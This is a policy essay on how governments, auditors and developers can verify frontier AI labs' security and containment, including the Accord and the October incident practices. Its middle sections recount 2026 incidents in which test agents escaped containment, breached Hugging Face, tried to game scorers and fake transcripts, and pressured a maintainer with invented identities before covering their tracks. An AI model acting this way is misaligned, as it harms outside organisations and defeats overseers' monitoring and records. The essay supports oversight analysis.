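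Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses. Nevo expects attackers to benefit sooner, because a company has to evaluate a new tool, get approval for it and coordinate its use across critical systems, while an attacker can simply try it. That seems plausible for most organisations, but less obviously true of a frontier developer, which has its own models before anyone else.

Encryption can also weaken with age. In early December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, although US officials added that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. An intelligence service can collect encrypted data now and read it once it has the means. The SL5 draft relies on encrypted links between buildings and encrypted storage for moving weights, so a thief might eventually be able to decrypt a stolen copy that is useless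 today. Weights lose value as newer models overtake them, so later decryption is less serious for a developer than for a foreign ministry that must keep secrets for decades.

Attackers' motives can also change. Thiergart and colleagues design mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research, because its models would then be worth more to a rival state. Security that was sufficient for an earlier chatbot could be far too weak for a model that can do the work of a research department. Any conclusion that security is sufficient must therefore be specific to a date, a model and a class of attacker, and there must be a reason to expect it to hold until the next check.

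### What a model's hacking ability reveals about its developer

As with safeguards, a model's high score on a simulated network raises the standard that the developer's security must meet. It does not show whether the developer meets that standard, because the test does not include the developer's own computers. RAND deliberately avoids saying which security level a given model requires. However, the score indicates what attacks the developer may face once others have comparable models.

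A developer could use the same ability to produce relevant evidence. It could have the model attack a faithful copy of the developer's own network to try to reach a dummy set of weights, then report how far the model got with and without security staff responding. If the model reached the weights, that would show that the network needs work. Otherwise, the formula above would apply, with a detection rate that depends on how good the model is and how closely the copy matches the original. Government bodies might learn more about security from one such exercise than from many scores on test networks that no organization uses.

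### What governments could add

The four obstacles to knowing the detection rate are smaller for a government than for anyone else. An intelligence agency has secret knowledge of attackers and their methods, and it can investigate people and suppliers in ways that a private company can't. Nevo proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises in which the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems with zero-days, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials. The developer would then have to fix critical findings quickly. Banerjee and Aarne also want intelligence agencies to test developers' infrastructure, and want private specialists to try to poison their models.

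The case for public help is also economic. Nevo points out that a developer suffers only part of the harm if a foreign state compromises its model, and that a company may fall behind if it spends heavily on security and its rivals don't. He expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. Even a conscientious company might decide that it shouldn't pay alone to protect the whole country from a hostile intelligence service.

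The US government has begun to offer AI companies help with security. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the companion to Executive Order 14409, gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop security partnerships with "willing" AI companies. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, joint red-team exercises, help with vetting staff, research that companies can't do alone, and better physical and digital protection for data centres. They may also include the kind of technical support that defence contractors receive. Another aim is to counter distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers without needing access to its weights.

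This list closely matches the gaps in private evidence. Testers could use intelligence on attackers to decide what to imitate, government red teams could try at least some of the methods that commercial firms don't have, and vetting would address the insiders whom no short exercise can simulate. If such a team raised the detection rate for state attacks from 30% to 90%, its clean result would be much stronger evidence than any a company could buy. Security itself would probably improve as well.

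Companies' participation under the memorandum is voluntary, and agencies can provide any, all or none of the kinds of help it lists. Government involvement doesn't guarantee strong security either, since RAND's examples of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches include several US intelligence agencies. Companies may also hesitate to share information. The Congressional Research Service expects that developers who join the separate testing framework under Executive Order 14409 could get closer security collaboration, but might face more probing questions about their models' design and training data.

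Other parts of the memorandum could eventually produce criteria for judging a system's security. Within the same 120 days, officials were to draw up baseline AI security practices for national security agencies and standard methods for testing AI systems, including ways to verify high-security ones. These apply to AI that the agencies use. A developer that wanted to sell to the agencies might have to meet these standards, and other customers could then ask whether it had, if the government published enough about them for the question to make sense.

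Section 4(c) does not itself require anyone to report a joint exercise's findings to outsiders. The agency would roughly know its team's detection rate, because it would know which methods the team had used and which it had held back. A hospital that learned only that the exercise had taken place would not know whether the team had reached the weights. If it also learned that the team had failed, it still could not choose between 59% and 91%.

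## What the 2026 agent incidents revealed about reporting

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic left the systems they were permitted to use and got into other organisations' computers. These were failures of containment, which neither capability results nor jailbreak tests measure. The incidents show who finds out first about such failures and whether officials had any warning. Developers may have told officials more in confidence than anyone has published, so a government may have known earlier than the public record shows.

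### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this while taking ExploitGym, a dangerous-capability evaluation that tests how well a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation.

The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, when one left a note for others during a training run. By August, OpenAI had identified several occasions when its staff or systems had noticed something wrong.

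| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp that the board existed or why it mattered |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
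| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs and investigated |

The agents had regained internet access by 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Hugging Face noticed first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that it had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced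 two of them during its own response. OpenAI made its own public disclosure the following day.

Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* gives an earlier date. It relays a Reuters report in which two people said that OpenAI realised on 16 July, after Hugging Face's post, that its agent was the source. The four days matter for judging how quickly OpenAI admitted responsibility. In both versions, Hugging Face had published news of the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

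OpenAI's first public account made its monitoring look better than the later one did. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", and described its findings as preliminary. The technical report dates the internal alert to 19 July, six days after the compromise of Hugging Face ended, and adds that nothing at the time connected the alert to Hugging Face. The warnings from late May and 27 June appeared in the August report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised as a series of signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

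As far as the public record shows, the FBI was the first government body to learn of the attack, and it learned from the victim, Hugging Face. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the company told law enforcement about the intrusion, and Fox Business reports that it had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI approached it about the attack. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed by 23 July, according to a White House official cited in CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. OpenAI's August summary gives dates for notifying Hugging Face and the maker of the compromised internal service, but none for notifying a government. In September, members of a Senate subcommittee were still writing to OpenAI's chief executive for answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging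 Face Breach*.

A capability report did give some warning. OpenAI's July statement cites UK AISI's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, could increasingly sustain long and complex cyber operations. Such a finding is a good reason to strengthen containment, but officials could not have learned from it that agents in OpenAI's research network were already passing messages to each other, or that staff would let a suspicious run continue.

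Officials may also never have tested the model that caused most of the damage. It was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the government agreements focus mainly on models planned for public release.

The most important gap was probably in monitoring. OpenAI did not run its systems for detecting signs of misconduct in its models' written reasoning on these tests. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so they would be expected to do well on this case. An extra alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they did not act on the alert on 27 June. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can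 establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests and the Medicare portal

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest test. How much of that delay counts against Anthropic depends on when it learned of the breaches. Late discovery would call for better monitoring, and waiting to disclose a known breach would call for better disclosure rules.

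If a developer or contractor misconfigures a test, the capability score could still look normal, because a model that breaks into a real company's server may have shown the same skill as one that breaks into a simulated server. An official who received only the score would have no reason to suspect that anything had gone wrong. A record of the outside systems the model contacted, checked against a list of those it was allowed to contact, would help reveal the mistake.

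Such failures are not rare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. UK AISI has also had an incident during cyber testing.

The third case affected a government directly. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and between 10 and 40 days after learning of it. Unless the portal's operators had noticed the access themselves, they would not have known during that time to check their logs or fix whatever had let the agent in.

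The Australian government could have learned that an agent had entered this portal from records of the agent's online activity, but not from any capability score. OpenAI took at least six weeks to learn of the access, which points to a monitoring problem regardless of what weakness the agent used.

OpenAI may have learned of the Medicare access through a wider review of what its models had done on the internet. On 25 September it announced that this review had led it to notify dozens of third parties, including governments, universities and public agencies, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*. OpenAI explained this partly by saying that research tasks often direct models to authoritative public sources. *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that those affected included the US Securities and Exchange Commission,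 the Department of Education and the Department of Commerce, which tests OpenAI's models through CAISI.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI described only "a small number of cases" in which its models used exposed credentials on other services. The September review covered more kinds of behaviour, including models posting unwanted material on public wikis, so the two statements aren't directly comparable. Even so, anyone relying on the July statement would have underestimated how many organisations were affected. OpenAI has consistently described the attack on Hugging Face as the most severe case it has found.

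These notices serve a different purpose from the reports that developers send to CAISI or UK AISI. Each gives one organisation the information it needs about its own systems, but doesn't show whether the same thing happened elsewhere. OpenAI generally withholds the names of those affected when necessary to protect them, and lets them decide whether to go public. A testing body that received every notice could look for patterns across companies and examine whether a developer's containment was improving or worsening.

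### What METR and Redwood examined

On 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its technical report, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a joint review of the Hugging Face attack. The review gives outsiders a far more detailed view of what the agents did than any published government test of OpenAI's models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers spent six days on site at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the model that led the attack. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use.

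OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit, with about 285 transcripts selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers pointed out gaps in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit it gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, found through a simple search for agents that used the main board. The reviewers then took a random sample of 100 messages and tried to trace each to its sender. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This check matters because a developer that chooses what reviewers see can mislead them without altering any documents.

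The review found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the review for Redwood, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. The internal prototype accounted for most of the rest.

METR and Redwood also concluded that most of the agents seemed to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it, whereas OpenAI had said in July that they broke in to get test solutions. Many were attempting tasks that could not be completed as intended, and they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject correct answers obtained by cheating. Some therefore looked for ways to falsify their own records. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked output, although the examples the reviewers found were small, easily spotted experiments.

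This finding matters for reporting in general because a government that accepts a developer's test results is relying on records of what the model did, and these agents were trying to corrupt such records. The reviewers found no case in which an agent succeeded in rewriting its transcript, but they could not rule one out.

OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on a narrow scope of seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed. They left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs, and whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

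The dates also limited the review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for a review of 7 to 13 July only. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The warnings in late May came before the agreed period. The decision to let the run continue was made within it, on 27 June, but none of the seven questions covered how OpenAI's staff had responded. The review did not set out to assess whether OpenAI can now contain its agents, so a hospital that wants to know this will not find the answer there.

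Over six days, three reviewers each had about 70 transcripts a day to read, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They therefore gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and they made mistakes that the reviewers sometimes took a while to notice. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out that Sol lied in some of its analysis.

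OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the review except the review's general scope and terms, and it limited the reviewers to thirty verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning. The reviewers state at the top that OpenAI made no further redactions important to their conclusions, other than those noted in the text. They were also concerned that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They write that this concern affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, but that they stand by their conclusions. An accountant might regard that as a threat to independence. The reviewers deserve credit for disclosing it, and anyone whose access depends on an invitation will face the same pressure.

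Some readers thought the terms too restrictive. One commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a version of the review posted on the forum LessWrong. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. The criticism was aimed at OpenAI, not the reviewers, and METR itself has asked for more than it got in this review. In July it called on companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers.

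### The October 2026 incident practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that arise while companies train or test AI agents. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISSI developed them with the NSA and CISA, drawing on its experience of testing frontier models. The practices use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI" because an executive order directs federal agencies to do so.

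According to a legal summary in The National Law Review, the document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The AI system itself causes a control incident, unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which somebody attacks a system. If an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it does not count as a control incident.

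The attack on Hugging Face clearly fits the definition. A misconfigured test is harder to classify. If a tester mistakenly tells an agent to break into a real company and it does, the agent has arguably done as it was told. But the document's examples include an agent that exploits a weakness introduced by human error, so a mistake in the setup would not automatically rule a case out.

The practices recommend notifying government in two stages. A developer should first meet its legal obligations, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA and law enforcement. It should then voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These voluntary reports should concentrate on what the agents did without permission and why, not only on which systems they compromised. The developer should also notify every organisation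 whose systems its agents entered, including those that were not the final target, and give their responders timelines and transcripts.

If OpenAI had followed these practices in May, officials might have heard about the message board and the forbidden internet access about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. That warning would have been much more useful than a capability score, because it concerned the containment that later failed. But a company can report only what it has recognised, and on 5 July the leaders handling OpenAI's response still did not understand the significance of what one of its teams had seen in late May. A developer with poor internal communication could follow the guidance in good faith and still have nothing to report to CAISSI.

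Other practices address mistakes from July. One is for developers to confirm containment works before restarting, for example by replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. Another is for people to verify key facts and models from a different family to cross-check them, which would have reduced METR's reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol.

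The National Law Review's summary lists engaging external auditors among the preparations a company should make in advance, alongside drills and a system for scoring severity. Engaging them early could matter a great deal, because the auditors' access, scope and right to publish could then be settled before either side knew what they would find. METR and Redwood agreed their terms with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the public disclosure, and started work that evening. The summary also calls a forensic audit by an independent third party advisable when a company shares information with the public. It does not mention a standard for the auditors to apply or a requirement to send their findings to the government.

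The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, and the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. That would give companies a reason to follow the practices, but it could also make them more guarded. Developers following the practices would keep the logs, transcripts and model versions that investigators need, and an injured party's lawyers would want the same material. The National Law Review therefore advises companies to have a lawyer direct incident investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. Privilege can keep an investigation's findings out of court, and a company may be reluctant to risk losing it by showing those findings to CAISSI or an outside auditor.

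## Whether the government bodies can vouch for what they receive

Even if a developer gives CAISSI a complete account of its tests, incidents and defences despite its lawyers' caution, the developer's customers benefit only if CAISSI is free to judge that account, has enough staff to check it, and shares its conclusions. CAISSI would also have to keep the account secure, because a thief could exploit the weaknesses it lists.

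### Who the testers answer to

CAISI is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. Two former government officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Some critics worry that this could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that the centre's findings might be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

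Both predictions could come true. More money would let CAISSI test more thoroughly, while outsiders would have less reason to expect it to report a finding that the White House disliked. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISSI finding. But in April 2026 the White House removed the centre's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Any later director would know that keeping the job depends on the White House's approval.

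Officials can also ignore the centre. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the company to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Chris Fall, who led CAISI at the time, had reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities and later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Even so, Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, and attributes that outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president.

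The centre's mandate creates a less obvious conflict. Oduro (2025) points out in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the centre in June 2025, he also gave it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Announcing that an American developer had poor security would be awkward for such a body, because foreign regulators would quote the finding.

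Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this concentration of roles leaves no outside party with the expertise to catch errors. If the NSA set its threshold too high and missed a dangerous model, the people who chose the threshold would be the best placed to notice.

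The Federation, a policy research group, proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres don't depend on developers' money, so they have no stake in whether a model counts as covered. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

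This would probably catch some technical mistakes. It would do less for independence from the government, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, and a centre that relies on defence contracts might hesitate to tell the agency that its threshold is wrong. The proposal also concerns the assessment of models, so the assessors would not examine a developer's security unless somebody widened their task.

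UK AISI has less reason to protect American companies, but it needs access to their models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Earlier that month Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without British testing. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had not given any organisation outside the US access to the model, so the company does not appear to have singled out the institute.

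Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, by 12 October. The institute can reach its own conclusions about the models it receives, but other people decide which models it receives.

### Money, staff and leaders

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to the Associated Press. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it counts half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, and says UK AISI has almost six times as much. By these comparisons, UK AISI probably spends roughly $80 million (eight times $10 million) to $90 million (six times $15 million) a year.

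*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a *New York Times* report carried by The Indian Express, puts the institute's government funding much higher, at £360 million (about $480 million). That is presumably a total for several years, so comparing it with CAISSI's annual $10 million would exaggerate the gap.

The institute has roughly 100 employees, according to the same article. Transformer says this is more than three times CAISI's staff, so the American centre would have about 30 people. CAISI's staff include some of the strongest technical specialists in Washington, such as Paul Christiano, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI.

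UK AISI has a stronger public record than CAISI. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This is only weak evidence that CAISI's testers are less able, because they may have reported findings in confidence, and in 2025 they found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Still, customers can't credit CAISI for work that nobody has described publicly.

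CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. Fall replaced Burns, then resigned after a few months. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. UK AISI also changed directors within a year, from Adam Beaumont to de Zoete, but it has had its own director to answer for its work.

Some members of Congress want to strengthen the American centre. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, while a separate draft bill would authorise $100 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the increase to $20 million would let the centre do roughly what it does now, slightly better and at a slightly larger scale.

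More money alone would not be enough, because some testing methods don't exist yet. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. Older methods check whether the agent booked the right flight, so they can miss a serious mistake made along the way.

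Even UK AISI has few staff for judging developers' security. If all of CAISSI's staff spent a year attacking one company, they would do about 30 person-years of work, and UK AISI's staff would do about 100. The draft SL5 standard is designed for attackers who could do 2,000 person-years. The NSA is much better equipped to imitate such an attacker, but it is the body whose findings the public is least likely to see.

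### How CAISI's public assessments stopped

CAISI used to publish some of its assessments. In June 2026, about a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing while the government implemented the order. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this, citing people familiar with the matter, and its report appears in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies internally.

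The instruction sounded temporary, but the centre was still not publishing its research in November. In August, Congress had begun asking why. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

White House officials also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Hindustan Times. The removal may not have affected the agreements, but it made it harder for outsiders to check which companies had promised what.

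Some work has still been published. In July AISI published a preliminary assessment, made with CAISI, of the hacking ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3. It found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models, a result unlikely to embarrass the US government. In October CAISSI's partner Scale AI released DualChem and tested about 30 frontier models on it. FedScoop reported that the models got roughly half the questions right, with the best reaching about 67%, and that they often answered questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous.

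Federal agencies have also continued to publish advice. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes their October guidance on containing AI agents as the government's most detailed on securing test environments. Buyers can learn from it what a careful developer should do, but not whether any particular developer does it. They can learn even less from the White House testing framework, which is unpublished, because they can't see the measures officials are using.

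The British institute is more open. It published findings on Anthropic's Mythos Preview six days after the company announced the model. It also names models in many of its reports on capabilities, but is more guarded about weaknesses in safeguards. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* noted in January 2026 that the institute had published detailed evaluations of only two named models and had anonymised its results for 22 others.

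### What a secret verdict is good for

Governments have good reasons to keep much of this work secret. Publishing a description of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. If the NSA published its cyber threshold, a developer could train a model to score just below it, and foreign intelligence services would learn what American officials can measure. Companies may also be more candid with officials if they expect their disclosures to stay confidential.

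These reasons apply mainly to test methods and unfixed weaknesses, and much less to the date of a test, the version tested and the kinds of attack covered. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He wants officials to explain their decisions in public.

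A secret verdict can still be useful to the state. Officials who learned that a developer's security was weak could stop buying its products, offer help, or warn companies that run critical infrastructure. Under the accounting definition, the state could be the intended user of an assurance report. If competent, independent examiners tested the developer against clear criteria and reported to a minister, the minister would have assurance, but nobody else would.

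A hospital might try to infer an agency's secret verdict on a developer's security from whether the developer releases its model. Suppose the hospital's administrator is 50% confident that the security is good. The agency examines the developer and reaches the right answer, and the developer then releases the model. If the developer would have released it whatever the agency found, the release provides no information about the verdict, and the administrator should remain 50% confident.

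If private pressure stops half of all releases after a bad verdict, a release is twice as likely when the security is good, so the administrator's confidence that it is good should rise from 50% to 67%. With a published verdict, the administrator would know whether the security was good. Even to reach 67%, the administrator would need to know that the agency had examined the developer's security and how often its pressure works, and the government publishes neither.

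Leaving announcements to developers doesn't solve this, because when a company says nothing, a customer can't tell whether the agency found a problem, found none, or never looked.

### Security at the testing bodies

Giving outside testers access to a developer's systems can also give attackers a way in. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe the risks of such access as "poorly mapped and inadequately standardised". They wrote the study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, after consulting 39 experts.

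The study sorts the risks into seven categories. Somebody might steal a model, reconstruct its abilities from its answers, tamper with it, or use the access to bypass its safeguards. An evaluator might also expose material by accident, lose its login details to an intruder, or keep its access after the work ends.

The severity of these risks depends on the evaluator's level of access. With "black-box" access, testers can only send a model questions and read its answers. With "white-box" access, they can also examine its weights, training data and internal documents, which may include the security architecture. Deeper access allows a more rigorous evaluation but makes a leak more damaging. If a developer protected its weights to SL4 but gave a copy to an evaluator at SL2, a thief would only have to defeat the evaluator's defences.

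Google supported the study by Hurel and colleagues, and developers have an interest in strict conditions on outside access. However, Hurel and colleagues recommend that security concerns should not get in the way of safety-critical evaluation. The study covers access by private evaluators and independent researchers, but not by government regulators. Many of the risks come from the access itself, so they would also apply to CAISI or UK AISI. Government bodies have classified facilities that most private evaluators lack, but they also attract more determined spies.

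UK AISI had a serious failure of its own in July 2026. It ran a cyber test 122 times across seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

That is 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 1 of Sol's 35. The comparison is rough because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

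In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When challenged publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and acknowledges that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

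The institute had some warning before the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. In April it had reported that an agent inside one of its test environments had worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face during a cyber test.

Security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour, but some of the activity had gone unnoticed for up to three days. General security monitoring detected the traffic, because the institute had no system for watching this kind of test as it ran. The incident is mainly evidence about containment, since no agent attacked the institute's own systems. Slow detection also matters for confidentiality, because an intruder copying a developer's documents might have gone unnoticed for just as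 long.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, changed how it runs them. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during the tests, and a reassessment of how staff design the tests and their environments. By 1 October AISI could resume most evaluations, though it called this only the first phase of the work. The changes had limited the most dangerous cyber testing at the better-funded of the two institutes for about two months.

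The institute also said it intended to have METR review the incident, a sensible step for a body that asks developers to accept outside scrutiny. Readers know about the failure because UK AISI published one of the more detailed accounts available. They have no comparable account from CAISI or the NSA, so the incident doesn't show that UK AISI is less secure than either.

### Whether any of them certifies a developer

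None of the three bodies appears to have said that it certifies a developer's safeguards or security. In 2024, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the institute's mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of AI safety. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that the institute neither approves nor bans models. Its findings are not binding, and safety institutes in different countries use different methods. Raconteur reports that some people therefore deny that such tests can be a basis for declaring a model safe or unsafe.

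CAISSI has no more authority. Neither the companies nor the rest of the federal government have any legal duty to listen to it.

The NSA formally designates models as "covered frontier models", but this is closer to a hazard label than a certificate. A "trusted partner" is an organisation that receives early access to a covered model. There are no public criteria for choosing these partners, and the Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish some. A hospital that saw "trusted partner" in a supplier's brochure could easily mistake it for official approval of the supplier's security.

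RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes governments, which seek access so that the state can see and assess a model before anyone else, from independent evaluators, which seek it to provide assurance. That distinction fits this record, and the US agencies seem to accept a similar division of labour. Their October guidance advises developers to have independent external auditors and evaluators assess their containment, monitoring and incident detection, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

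## What independent audits and mandatory review would add

An auditor could publish a conclusion about a developer, measured against stated criteria, which government testers mostly don't do. By December 2026 several developers had agreed to give auditors or evaluators access, and some lawmakers wanted to make outside checks compulsory. Most of these plans cover how AI models behave, and fewer cover protecting model weights from theft.

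### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon also develop frontier models but are not on the list. Each signatory agreed to four layers of control:

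1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

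Each layer is a check on the ones before it. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff mistakenly let a suspicious test run continue. An internal team that reviewed how staff handled alerts might have caught the mistake, and so might an auditor who looked at a sample of alerts.

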